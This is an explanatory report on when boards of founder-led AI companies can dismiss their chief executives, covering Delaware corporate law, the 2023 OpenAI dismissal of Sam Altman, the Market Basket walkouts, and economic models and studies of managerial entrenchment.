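# Board authority and chief executive power in founder-led AI companies

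## What a board may decide and what a chief executive can prevent

A company's board of directors normally has the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but that right can be very hard to use in a founder-led company, one whose chief executive founded or co-founded it. The best-known case is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whose board dismissed Sam Altman, the co-founder and chief executive, on November 17, 2023. OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nobody disputed the directors' power to dismiss him, but early on November 22 the company announced that he was coming back. Of the four directors who had remained after the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO, establishes new board*.

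### Directors, officers and the default rule

A board is a small group that oversees a company and makes its largest decisions. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors. Most directors have other jobs and learn about the business mainly from board meetings and the papers management sends them. Officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, run the company day to day. One person can be both a director and an officer, as Altman was until his dismissal.

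Most large AI developers are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(a) of the state's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A majority of the directors present at a valid meeting decides, unless the charter or bylaws require a larger vote. Three votes are therefore normally enough on a board of five. Under section 142, the bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve. Every American state has an equivalent of section 141, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook.

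Shareholders cannot bypass the board, even when they own most of the company. In 2015 a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers, in a case where the majority shareholder wanted to remove the chief executive. According to *Gorman v. Salamone*, an account of the case by the law firm Hodgson Russ, such an owner would normally elect friendly directors and have them remove the chief executive. Section 141(k) makes this possible by usually letting holders of a majority of the votes remove directors without giving a reason.

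A founder gets no special protection under these rules. Eldon Klaassen founded the software company Allegro in 1984 and still held most of its common stock in November 2012, when the other four directors dismissed him at a regular board meeting. They had planned it for weeks without telling him because they worried about what he might do while he still had access to the bank accounts, the intellectual property and the staff. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Jacobs, 2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors did not have to give him advance notice.

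Founders have sometimes tried to change the default by contract. The founder of BRP Group, an insurance business, sold shares to the public but kept an agreement that required his approval to dismiss the chief executive, who was his son. It lasted as long as he and the other early owners kept at least 10% of the shares. In *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc* (Laster, 2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, ruled the veto invalid. The law has since moved in founders' favor. Later in 2024 the legislature amended the statute to let boards grant contractual rights to stockholders (Saul Ewing, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*). *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case* (Stark, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the state's Supreme Court decided that agreements that conflict with section 141(a) are voidable,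 not void, so a shareholder who waits too long to sue can lose. It is unclear whether either change would save the BRP veto, because the Court of Chancery also struck it down under section 142. Still, the board's right to dismiss the chief executive is only a default, and its strength at a given company depends on that company's documents.

### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

AI companies have also used two less familiar legal forms. One is a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. Its directors serve a stated purpose, and investors in a business it controls cannot vote them out. OpenAI worked this way in 2023. The board that dismissed Altman belonged to a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which governed the rest of OpenAI, and the board's independent directors owned no stake in the business.

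A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's commercial business became one in October 2025, under the control of the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove all of the business's directors.

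These arrangements allow for directors or trustees, here called mission guardians, whom investors do not choose and who may put the company's purpose above profit. The arrangements change who picks the directors and what the directors must weigh, but they do not make a chief executive easier to replace.

### Formal authority and de facto power

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. A plainer name for real authority is de facto power, the ability to determine what happens in practice, whoever holds the legal right.

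In their model, the gap between formal and real authority comes from information. A principal, such as a board, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as the chief executive, proposes one. The principal learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favorite. An uninformed one does best to approve whatever the agent suggests, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. So the agent gets his way with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If a board understands the choices one time in five and its chief executive always understands them, the board has formal authority over every decision, but the chief executive has real authority over 80% of them. The board accepts this as long as the two sides' interests overlap enough. Its expected payoff, before subtracting the effort of informing itself,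 is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, where *B* is the value of its favorite project and *α* is the fraction of that value it can expect from the agent's favorite. The agent has more power when the principal is overloaded or a decision is urgent.

This fits the OpenAI board's complaint, which was about candor and therefore about information, but not what happened next. The directors overruled Altman as completely as they could, by firing him, rather than deferring to him because they lacked information. By November 22 it was clear that their decision would not last. Aghion and Tirole leave an "exit option" out of their basic model because the agent never does badly enough in it to want to quit. They mention only in a footnote that who prevails may also depend on bargaining power, or on an organization's wish to keep key people.

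Market Basket, a supermarket chain with ninety stores in New England and more than 30,000 employees, shows both mechanisms. Arthur T. Demoulas, its chief executive from 2008, told the directors in 2012 that "There's only one boss in the company." In June 2014 a new board majority fired him, citing his failure to give the board information. This part of the case fits Aghion and Tirole's model. Then the employees walked out, customers stayed away and many suppliers refused to fill orders. All the stores eventually closed, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. Within about two months the relatives who had backed the dismissal agreed to sell their shares to Demoulas and his sisters for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive. This account comes from *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, in which Laster (2026) found that Demoulas had led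 the walkout while taking care to be able to deny it.

An exit threat defeated the board in 2014, although the board's legal right stayed intact throughout. An exit threat is a credible threat by staff, investors or the chief executive to take people, money or business elsewhere. In this case, staff and customers carried it out.

The case before Laster concerned Demoulas's second dismissal. In 2025 three outside directors suspended him after hearing that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout, and later terminated him. By the time of trial nobody disputed that the decision was legally valid, only whether the directors had acted in good faith. Laster upheld it. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that boards may remove even successful chief executives without warning. That is correct as a matter of law, but a court ruling can't make cashiers come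 to work or customers shop, so the prospect of winning in court is little comfort to a board that fears a walkout.

A walkout does not show whether the board was right. Economists call a manager entrenched when the manager is safe from dismissal even though a replacement would serve the company's owners or purpose better. Staff who strike for a good manager may be right that a replacement would not be better. Laster thought Demoulas an excellent operator, and the 2014 boycott strengthened customers' loyalty to the brand.

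### Unaffordable dismissals and founders with the votes

People often describe any powerful founder as someone the board "can't fire". The phrase runs together two situations with different causes.

The boards of Market Basket in 2014 and of OpenAI had the right to dismiss their chief executives, and neither chief executive had the votes to take that right away. Demoulas's side of the family had become a minority among Market Basket's shareholders, and Altman could not use shares to remove OpenAI's directors because a nonprofit has none. In both cases, the obstacle to dismissal was what would happen to the company once it took effect.

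In other companies the founder holds enough votes to replace the board, often through super-voting shares, whose share of the votes far exceeds their economic stake. If the directors dismiss such a founder, he can remove them and elect others who will reinstate him, without needing a walkout. The directors' right to dismiss him is therefore weak. But his power to replace them depends on the company's voting terms. After his dismissal, Klaassen tried to use his majority of the common stock to remake Allegro's board. The Court of Chancery let him remove one director and elect another but held his other changes invalid. Under the terms he had agreed with investors in 2007, holding most of the common stock did not let him elect most of the directors.

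Voting problems and dependence on a chief executive need different remedies. Rewriting the charter can fix a voting problem if the founder agrees, but it doesn't help a board that already has every power it needs and can't use it without doing the company serious harm. Voting rights are also easier to check, because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose them, whereas dependence on a chief executive may stay hidden until somebody tries to remove him. A company can have some of both problems. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the general shareholder vote when the company went public in November 2026, while a separate trust appoints four of its seven directors. On paper, the founders cannot vote out that majority, but voting figures cannot show whether it could dismiss a founder without serious harm to the company.

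### Why AI developers may be exposed

Many companies depend on their chief executive to some degree. There are reasons to expect AI developers to depend on theirs more, though each reason needs a qualification.

Founder-led AI companies repeatedly need huge amounts of outside money. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI within months of ChatGPT's release, and by June 2026 Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion and competing with OpenAI and SpaceX to go public first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. A company that funds itself from profits can survive a bad quarter after dismissing its chief executive, but one that must soon raise money has to persuade investors who may have invested because of the founder. This pressure protects the founder only if those investors prefer the founder to any likely successor.

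The most valuable asset of founder-led AI companies is a small number of researchers who can leave within days, taking much of what they know with them. In November 2023, OpenAI's researchers could have gone to Microsoft, whose leaders "were ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to return had failed, as Altman told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. A threat to leave can succeed without anyone acting on it. Altman wrote in the same message that the company had not lost a single employee.

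These companies also depend on very few suppliers of computing power. O'Brien (2023) reported on the day of the dismissal that Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and provided computing for its systems. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) describes a similar exposure at Anthropic, which was buying computing from a direct competitor, SpaceX's xAI division, under a contract that either side could end on 90 days' notice. It estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. This dependence is a weakness for the company, but it strengthens the chief executive's position only if the supplier would treat a successor worse.

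Finally, in a young company the same few founders have often recruited the senior staff and won over the investors, so loyalties that would be spread more widely elsewhere are concentrated on one or two people. Economists would count some of this as manager-specific investment, meaning spending, hiring or deal-making that is worth more under the present manager than under the best replacement.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from shareholders to protect their missions but left themselves open to "superstakeholders", meaning employees, suppliers and others with a large stake in future profits. It describes OpenAI's workforce as "irreplaceable" and credits the workforce and Microsoft with reinstating Altman. That may well be right, but the argument is about pressure toward profit, which need not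 favor any particular chief executive. Investors and staff who want profit can be expected to drop a founder who stands in its way.

Altman himself wrote that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me." He was being gracious, so the remark deserves little weight, but if it was true, the board could replace his skill at running the company but not people's loyalty to him.

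### The claim and what would test it

In founder-led AI companies, staff, investors and suppliers may become so attached to the chief executive that the board can no longer use its right to dismiss them. This may be why OpenAI's board gave way, but both claims need to be tested.

The OpenAI case would support the claim that chief executives can prevent their own removal by making a company depend on them if the people who threatened to leave did so because of Altman, and the directors yielded because of that threat. The support would be stronger if the company already depended on Altman before the dismissal, especially through hiring and deals he had shaped. It would also help if boards elsewhere had kept or reinstated chief executives whom they had good reason to remove.

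Evidence that OpenAI's employees were mainly protecting the value of their shares would count against the claim, because another chief executive might have protected that value equally well. So would evidence that the board lost through its own mistakes, such as failing to explain itself or to line up a successor the staff would accept. Whatever happened at OpenAI, the general version of the claim would be weaker if other boards had dismissed founders and their companies had carried on. It would also be weaker if the protected founders were simply the best people for the job, since keeping a good chief executive is not entrenchment.

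Every test is hard to interpret because a board that expects to lose will not challenge the chief executive, and from outside it looks just like a board that is content. The problem is worse at private companies. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to make so little public.

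## Economic models of why boards keep chief executives they could dismiss

A board can be right to keep its chief executive even when it would prefer another, because a dismissal may cost more than the better manager would bring in. In several economic models, the chief executive creates much of that cost.

### A rule for dismissal

If directors care only about the company's future value, they should dismiss the chief executive only when a successor would add more value than they expect the company to lose from staff departures, withdrawn funding and general disruption.

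The risk of upheaval after a dismissal can protect a chief executive even when every director thinks a successor would be better. In a hypothetical example, a company is worth 100 under the incumbent and would be worth 110 under a successor, but dismissal carries a 40% chance of an upheaval that halves the company's value under the successor to 55. The expected value after a dismissal is therefore 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 55 = 88. This is less than 100, so the board keeps the incumbent.

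At those odds, a successor would have to make the company worth more than 125 to justify a dismissal, since 80% of 125 is 100. An incumbent who makes it worth 100 is therefore safe from any rival who would make it worth less than 125, and the gap between 100 and 125 is one way to measure entrenchment. If the board could reduce the chance of an upheaval to below about 18%, hiring the successor worth 110 would raise the company's expected value.

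The answer changes if the directors value something other than money. Suppose a board whose job is to protect the company's mission thinks the company is worth 20 to that mission under the incumbent and 60 under the successor. With the same 40% chance of losing half of that value, dismissal has an expected value of 48, so the board should dismiss the incumbent even though shareholders would lose. This may be why a nonprofit board would attempt a dismissal that an ordinary board would not, although the board's different goals do not make staff more likely to stay.

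Directors may also weigh personal costs. Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, give each director a cost *C* for dismissing the chief executive and a cost *S* for going against what shareholders believe is right. *C* might be a friendship, a board seat that depends on the chief executive, or a reputation for being easy to work with. A high *C* protects bad managers. A low *S* lets the board keep a good chief executive when shareholders mistake bad luck for bad management and demand a dismissal, but it also lets the board keep a poor one when shareholders judge correctly. OpenAI's directors had no shareholders to answer to in 2023, so on paper their *S* was zero, but employees and investors can impose similar costs without a vote.

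### Investments only the incumbent can run

The rule takes the successor's disadvantages as given. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, argue that managers partly choose them.

In one model, a manager decides how much of the company's money to put into a business that he runs better than any available replacement. The board allows the investment because it cannot judge it well, or because it likes the general strategy. The company cannot recover the money later by selling the assets. The manager and the board negotiate his pay, which here includes perks and pet projects, only after the money is spent. The board then compares the future profits it expects under him with those it expects under the best replacement. The bigger the difference, the more the manager can ask for.

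In one example, a railroad has spare cash and its chief executive is the best person to run a railroad. He spends the cash on upgrading the track, even if shareholders would gain more from a dividend, because a bigger railroad has more need of someone with his skills.

Let *a* be the incumbent's ability to manage the investment and *r* the replacement's, with *a* larger than *r*. An investment of size *I* costs *p* per unit and earns *aB*(*I*) under the incumbent or *rB*(*I*) under the replacement, where *B* rises with *I* but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The incumbent's advantage is (*a* − *r*)*B*(*I*), which keeps growing as the company invests more, even when the extra investment loses money.

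Before the manager's pay, shareholders do best where the last unit just covers its cost, at *aB*′(*I*) = *p*. Here *B*′(*I*) is the addition to *B* from one more unit of investment. The manager owns a fraction *s* of the shares, and his pay rises by *f*′ for each extra dollar of difference between himself and the replacement. He stops investing where

*s*[*aB*′(*I*) − *p*] + (1 − *s*)*f*′*B*′(*I*)(*a* − *r*) = 0.

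The term in square brackets is the profit or loss on the last unit of investment, and the manager bears only the fraction that matches his shareholding. The remaining term is his gain in pay. At the level of investment that is best for shareholders, the bracketed term is zero but his gain in pay is still positive, so he keeps investing until the loss on his own shares cancels that gain.

In an invented example, *B*(*I*) is 20 times the square root of *I*, with *a* = 1, *r* = 0.8, *p* = 1 and *f*′ = 0.1, and the manager owns 10% of the shares. Shareholders would like an investment of 100, which makes the company worth 100, but the manager chooses 139. The company's value falls by more than 3, to about 97, while his lead over the replacement grows from 40 to 47 and his pay rises by 0.7. Shleifer and Vishny observe that the waste can be very large even when total pay is a small part of the company's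 value.

Owning shares restrains the manager in this example. If he held 5% instead of 10%, he would invest 190 and the company would be worth only 86. Shleifer and Vishny restrict the model to managers with small holdings who want to stay, and note that a manager with a large enough stake might prefer to sell the company to a better manager. The model therefore fits founders with large stakes less well.

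This gives the manager a safer job, better pay and more freedom to set strategy. The board in the model still dismisses him if a replacement would outperform him by more than the board will tolerate, and a lax board tolerates a larger gap.

It is less obvious which investments at an AI company would work this way. A data center probably would not, since another competent chief executive could run it. Shleifer and Vishny rule out ordinary hiring because a new manager can dismiss the people the old one hired, which counts against the idea that founders protect themselves by recruiting.

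Shleifer and Vishny argue that employees' loyalty can protect a manager from dismissal. A manager can promise valued employees promotions, money or support for their projects without putting anything in writing. Employees believe the promises because they trust him, and they may expect less from a successor who never made them, so some will quit if he goes. A manager who wants protection therefore has a reason to leave promises unwritten even when he could easily write them down. At an AI company, the founder might verbally promise a research group computing time. Shleifer and Vishny's own example is Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left the company.

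A company's share price can jump when its chief executive suddenly dies, even though firing that person would have hurt shareholders. One economic explanation is that a dismissed executive can take loyal customers and staff along, whereas after a death the company probably keeps many of those relationships and no longer has to pay the executive for them.

Dependence on a chief executive is not in itself a sign of misconduct. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for shareholders too, but they argue that managers often take such investments further than they should.

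### People a company cannot own

A company whose main asset is talent can lose that asset, unlike the company in the railroad story, which keeps its track whatever happens. Bolton, Wang and Yang (2014) point out in *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management* that nobody can legally bind themselves to a firm in return for funding.

*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991) models an entrepreneur who borrows from an investor, promises a series of repayments, and can quit at any time. If he quits, the investor takes the project's physical assets and either puts them to their best other use or bargains with him over his return. If they bargain, she gets the larger of two amounts: the value of the assets without him, or half of what the project would still earn with him.

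Suppose the last year of a project will bring in 26 if the entrepreneur works and 8 if he doesn't. Even if he has promised to repay the investor 20, he can threaten to leave at the start of the year, and she will settle for 13, half of the 26. If the assets could earn 20 without him, she would get the full 20. Hart and Moore mention that the alternative to keeping him may be to run the assets with a new entrepreneur, so having a good successor available improves the investor's bargaining position even if she never appoints one. This is useful for boards to know, because they tend to think about succession only when they need a successor.

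An investor who foresees that the entrepreneur could leave will lend less. In one of Hart and Moore's examples, the project returns 37 over its life, but the entrepreneur can raise only 19 toward its cost. If the project cost 34, he would have to supply the other 15 himself, and if he couldn't, a profitable project would not go ahead. The freedom to leave therefore hurts founders too, at least until they have raised their money. Investors who put billions into a founder-led company must think either that the founder will stay on acceptable terms or that the company could do well enough without him.

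In Hart and Moore's model, the entrepreneur leaves alone and has no other job to go to. Rajan and Zingales also consider the people around him. Their *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) treats access to a critical resource, which can be a machine, a person or an idea, as a source of power separate from ownership. Whoever controls access decides who gets the chance to learn to work with the resource.

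*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) illustrates this with the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. Some of his power came directly from his own talent. The rest came from relationships the shareholders did not own, with colleagues and clients who had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive with anyone else.

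Rajan and Zingales think Saatchi's pay was reasonable given the power he had. They think the directors made their mistake years earlier, when they could have taken an interest in who reported to whom and which executives saw which clients. If a board leaves all of that to the chief executive, he may become the only link between the company's most important people.

They also argue that leaving has become easier because capital is much more available. Managers who once needed their employer's equipment can now raise money and buy their own. This is only partly true of advanced AI research, which needs more computing power than a few departing researchers could normally pay for. Unless a rich backer funds them or an established company takes them in, the staff's threat to continue the work elsewhere is weak, however much they like the dismissed chief executive.

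### Why staff may leave together

Each employee's decision to stay or leave depends on what the others do, which game theorists call a coordination problem. A research company that keeps most of its researchers is a good place to work and its shares may be valuable, but few people want to be among the last to leave.

Suppose staying is worth 100 to each employee if everyone stays, and its value falls steadily to 20 if everyone else leaves. A job elsewhere is worth 60. An employee who expects everyone else to stay does better by staying (100 against 60), and one who expects everyone else to leave does better by leaving (60 against 20), so both outcomes are stable. If exactly half the staff leave, staying and leaving are worth the same, but one more departure would start a shift toward everyone leaving, and one fewer would start a shift toward everyone staying.

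In this example, which uses invented numbers, the board dismisses a popular chief executive, and this lowers the value to employees of staying by 15. Separately, another company may offer every employee a job worth 90.

| Situation | Value of staying if everyone stays | Value of leaving | Share of departures at which the rest follow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chief executive in place, ordinary jobs elsewhere | 100 | 60 | 50% |
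| Chief executive dismissed, ordinary jobs elsewhere | 85 | 60 | 31% |
| Chief executive in place, offer to everyone | 100 | 90 | 13% |
| Chief executive dismissed, offer to everyone | 85 | 90 | 0% |

The company may survive the dismissal if only ordinary jobs are available elsewhere and employees believe most of their colleagues will stay. Once the offer is open to everyone, each employee does better by leaving whatever the others do, so the only stable outcome is that everyone leaves. Bringing the chief executive back makes staying together worthwhile again. In this example, the staff's threat to leave is credible and depends on whether he is chief executive.

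In the second row it might not be. Everyone might leave because each person expects the others to go, even though they would all prefer to stay together under the new chief executive. A mass departure is therefore weak evidence of loyalty, and a promise to leave is weaker still, since signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. This limits what can be inferred about loyalty from the letter that OpenAI's staff signed in 2023, when Microsoft was offering to employ them.

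In the last row, the board could make staying together better than taking the offer by adding a bonus worth more than 5 to each employee. But an employee who stayed after everyone else left would have only 5 plus the bonus, so the board must also convince people that their colleagues will stay. Naming a successor whom the staff respect could help make staying more attractive and persuade employees that others will stay too.

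A run of departures can destroy a business that is still making money, as has happened at law firms. The legal scholar John Morley counted 37 collapses of large law firms over thirty years, and most of the firms stayed profitable until they dissolved (Morley's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015). Morley (2019) adds that a collapse can begin even when it will leave the partners worse off. *Why Law Firms Collapse*, also by Morley, attributes these collapses to partner ownership. The partners who remain bear the falling profits and may have to hand back past pay if the firm becomes insolvent, so each departure gives the others more reason to leave.

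Morley thinks investor ownership would make law firms more stable, and AI developers have outside investors. But employees of AI developers often own shares too, and it is hard to say whether that makes the companies more or less stable. Rajan and Zingales discuss a trading exchange that gives shares to its customers. The shares give customers a common interest in the exchange's success, but are valuable only while people expect the exchange to succeed, so one misstep can put the arrangement at risk.

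This makes the 40% in the dismissal example very hard to estimate. It depends on what employees expect one another to do and on whether they think the directors will hold firm. If employees know that the board will back down, they risk almost nothing by threatening to leave.

### Friendly boards and missing information

The directors in these examples want a new chief executive and know enough to make the comparison. Long before anyone considers a walkout, a successful chief executive can make directors less likely to want a replacement and less able to make that comparison.

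Hermalin and Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) explains how boards become friendlier. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) sets out the steps. The board revises its opinion of the chief executive based on the company's early results. It can then replace him or bargain with him over his pay and who will sit on the board. Afterward, it decides whether more information about his ability is worth acquiring, and it can dismiss him if that information is unfavorable.

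That further check can only put a successful chief executive's job at risk, so he wants directors who are less inclined to make it. His results have shown that he is hard to replace, which gives him bargaining power.

The board concedes independence more readily than higher pay because it starts with the degree of independence it thinks best, and near the best point of a smooth curve a small move does very little harm. If the loss is 1 at one step away and 4 at two steps, it is only 0.01 at a tenth of a step. An extra dollar of salary always costs a dollar. So a board that bargains sensibly at every stage can end up much less independent than it began.

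This model fits OpenAI's board poorly. The directors dismissed Altman even though he had just presided over the success of ChatGPT. He may have gained bargaining power with investors and staff, but he had not used it to secure a board that would keep him.

A board may also keep a chief executive it should dismiss because it lacks information. In Aghion and Tirole's model from the previous section, a principal may stay uninformed because learning takes effort. Inderst and Mueller (2005), in *Keeping the Board in the Dark*, consider a chief executive who hides bad news on purpose. Before a board meeting, he learns how well the company is likely to do under his management. The directors cannot find this out on their own, however diligent they are. If the news is bad enough, they should replace him, so he keeps it to himself unless he has some reason to disclose it.

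Severance pay gives the chief executive a reason to reveal bad news that could get him dismissed, and how much he needs depends on how the company pays him while he stays. If he earns a flat salary of 5 for the coming period, he will reveal the news only for severance of at least 5. If he instead gets a bonus of 10 only when the company does very well, which normally happens half the time, the contract is still worth 5 to him when he signs. But once he knows that things are going badly, he may put his chances of the bonus at one in ten. Staying is then worth 1 to him, and severance of slightly more than 1 will persuade him to go.

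Inderst and Mueller find that a company should use severance pay to reduce concealment by the chief executive, without trying to eliminate it. Severance that encourages honesty costs money, and if it is too generous the chief executive may neglect the job and concentrate on leaving. It may also have little effect on a founder who is already rich or who thinks nobody else can be trusted with the company.

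Adams and colleagues describe the right to dismiss a chief executive as an option that is most valuable when the board is least sure about him, usually early in the job. Dismissal should also be easier then, because he has had little time to build loyalties or reshape the board, but the directors have seen few results. By the time they have seen more, a successful chief executive may have made himself hard to remove.

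### Reasons to protect a chief executive

Some economists think a degree of entrenchment is good for shareholders. Adams and colleagues simplify a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a chief executive does less useful work if the board can dismiss them too easily.

The chief executive can make an effort, such as spending two years mastering a technology of no use anywhere else, that costs him 1 and makes his current project more likely to succeed. His job, including his pay, is worth 10 to him. There is a 20% chance of an opportunity that only a new manager could exploit, which would be worth exactly as much to the company as keeping a chief executive who has made the effort.

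A strong board would use that opportunity as a threat, either replacing the chief executive or cutting his pay until the job was worth nothing to him, whether or not he had made the effort. He can expect 8 in either case, so he does not make the effort. A weak board can dismiss him only when the alternative is clearly better, which is true only if he has not made the effort. He gets 8 without the effort and 10 − 1 = 9 with it, so he makes it. Shareholders are better off with the weak board if the effort is valuable and such opportunities are rare.

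Deferred pay raises a similar difficulty. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* models owners who delay a manager's pay so that she cannot make little effort and profit from her successor's work. She will accept the delay only if she believes she will still be there to collect, and making her harder to dismiss gives her reason to believe it.

A friendlier board may also learn more from its chief executive. In work by Adams and Ferreira that Inderst and Mueller summarize, a chief executive who shares information gets better advice but becomes easier to monitor, so he may say more to directors he does not fear. Another argument for shielding chief executives is that it protects long-term projects. Google justified its share structure by saying that outside pressure tempts companies to "sacrifice long term opportunities to meet quarterly market expectations",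 a passage Fisman and colleagues quote.

Shleifer and Vishny mention a conjecture by DeAngelo and DeAngelo that shareholders might want to give managers voting control or generous severance, because a manager who already feels safe has less reason to make the company depend on him. If so, taking votes away from a founder with super-voting shares could encourage him to make the company more dependent on him, which is harder for outsiders to see than voting control.

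These arguments support giving chief executives some protection from dismissal, but most do not require that dismissal ruin the company. A severance agreement can compensate a manager for lost work with an amount both sides know beforehand. A founder whose company would fall apart without him has similar security, but nobody has agreed how much the company should lose if it dismisses him. The arguments also concern shareholders' money, so directors with a public purpose to protect would have to ask whether the long-term project they were sheltering served that purpose.

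### Quantities nobody has measured

The numbers in the examples above are all hypothetical, including those from Hart and Moore. To apply the dismissal rule, a director would need to know how the company would do under someone who has never run it, how likely a walkout is, and how much value it would destroy. The models show why each quantity matters, but they don't provide estimates of its size at OpenAI or any other company.

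These models are also easy to adjust to fit different outcomes. Adams and colleagues warn that it can be hard to tell whether a model's definite prediction reflects something true of companies or comes from one of its assumptions. They add that a board that looks badly designed may be the best available answer to a problem outsiders have missed. A chief executive who has kept the job for fifteen years could have overinvested like the railroad man, hidden bad news, earned the protection that Almazan and Suarez recommend, or simply done the job well. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that managers can do whatever they like merely because of their position, but concede that this idea would be extremely hard to disprove.

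Data on many companies, such as how often boards dismiss chief executives after poor results, can narrow this down a little. But a board could learn little from an average about whether its own researchers would leave.

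## Statistical studies of dismissals, loyal boards and founder replacement

Boards of the largest American companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives a year. The rate alone is not enough to tell whether that is too few, because it would also be low if most chief executives were good at the job or if replacing them were very expensive. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, tried to separate these explanations.

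### The price boards seem to put on a dismissal

Taylor took chief executives from Forbes magazine's annual list of executive pay and looked up every departure between 1970 and 2006 in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where he teaches, he counted a departure as a dismissal if the board or the newspaper described it that way, or if no death, illness or new job explained it. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011) points out that a chief executive who retires on six months' notice would not count, and neither would Google's Eric Schmidt, who had become executive chairman. Taylor concedes that his method "probably underestimates" the true rate of dismissal.

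In Taylor's model, directors cannot see the chief executive's ability and learn about it slowly, from profits and other signs such as changes in market share. They keep comparing him with a possible replacement of unknown ability, and dismiss him when they expect the improvement to outweigh the cost of replacing him.

The cost of dismissing a chief executive has two parts. The real cost comes out of the company's money and includes severance, headhunters' fees and the profits lost while a new team settles in. The other part, which Taylor calls entrenchment, covers what directors suffer personally, such as stress or the loss of an ally, and any preference they have for a comfortable relationship over shareholders' money. Nobody can observe the entrenchment cost, so Taylor infers it from how often boards dismiss chief executives. The model predicts that boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives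 a year if they counted only the real cost. They actually dismiss 2%, and Taylor estimates the entrenchment cost as the amount needed to explain the difference.

According to Taylor's abstract, the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, he put the total at about $1.3 billion, of which $300 million was real cost and $1 billion was entrenchment. The figures are compatible because the first is a minimum, but they are so far apart that the size of the cost is much less certain than its existence. On the larger figures, a board would keep a chief executive even if a replacement would add $800 million to the company's value, and shareholders would miss out on a net gain of $500 million.

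Taylor's model predicts that shareholder value would rise by 3% without entrenchment. Profitability would rise by only 0.5%, because a bad chief executive does some damage before the board finds out and extra dismissals cost money. Taylor adds that the model cannot show whether shareholders were wrong to accept entrenchment, since a friendly board may be needed to attract a talented chief executive.

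Taylor's estimate of entrenchment also differed by company size. In the larger half of the S&P 500, it was close to zero and slightly negative. He suggests that directors of very large companies are more visible and care more about their public reputations.

The method has a serious weakness when staff might quit over a dismissal, because the actual cost of a dismissal appears in the accounts only if the board goes through with it. A board that expects a dismissal to wreck the company will not try it, and the model will count the directors' reluctance as entrenchment, even though the dismissal would have cost shareholders heavily. Some of the $1 billion may therefore reflect reasonable fear. The estimate does not separate boards that are too friendly from boards that are frightened, and the two problems need quite different remedies.

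Lyman's 2025 draft, *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, adds pay to Taylor's framework. In its sample of 3,627 listed North American companies from the mid-1990s to 2019, boards dismissed about 3% of chief executives a year, and dismissals made up a quarter of all departures. The data firm exechange, which scores departures for signs of pressure, defines forced departures differently. Its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* counts about three in ten departures between 2017 and 2025 as forced, with a record in 2024.

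In Lyman's model, a chief executive can quietly divert the company's money to himself. Fear of dismissal discourages this, and so does pay that depends on results. When a chief executive is entrenched, meaning hard to dismiss, the board has to rely more on pay. Lyman estimates that removing entrenchment would cut average pay by 9.1%. Most of the extra money goes to good chief executives. Entrenchment is worth about $907,000 a year to those in the top fifth by ability and $45,000 to those in the bottom fifth.

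Lyman also finds that boards learn very slowly, and that about 40% of their initial uncertainty about the chief executive remains after fifteen years. Some chief executives who look excellent have mostly been lucky, and among the best-paid 10%, roughly one in four is less able than the average replacement. Running a company for fifteen years is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it may seem.

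Making boards more independent would apparently change little. Lyman estimates that replacing a chief executive costs a board with few independent directors only about 15% more than a board with many, once the directors' personal reluctance is included. Lyman agrees with Taylor that entrenchment is important, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both treat entrenchment as directors' personal reluctance to dismiss a chief executive and infer it largely from how seldom they do so, so the same objection applies to both.

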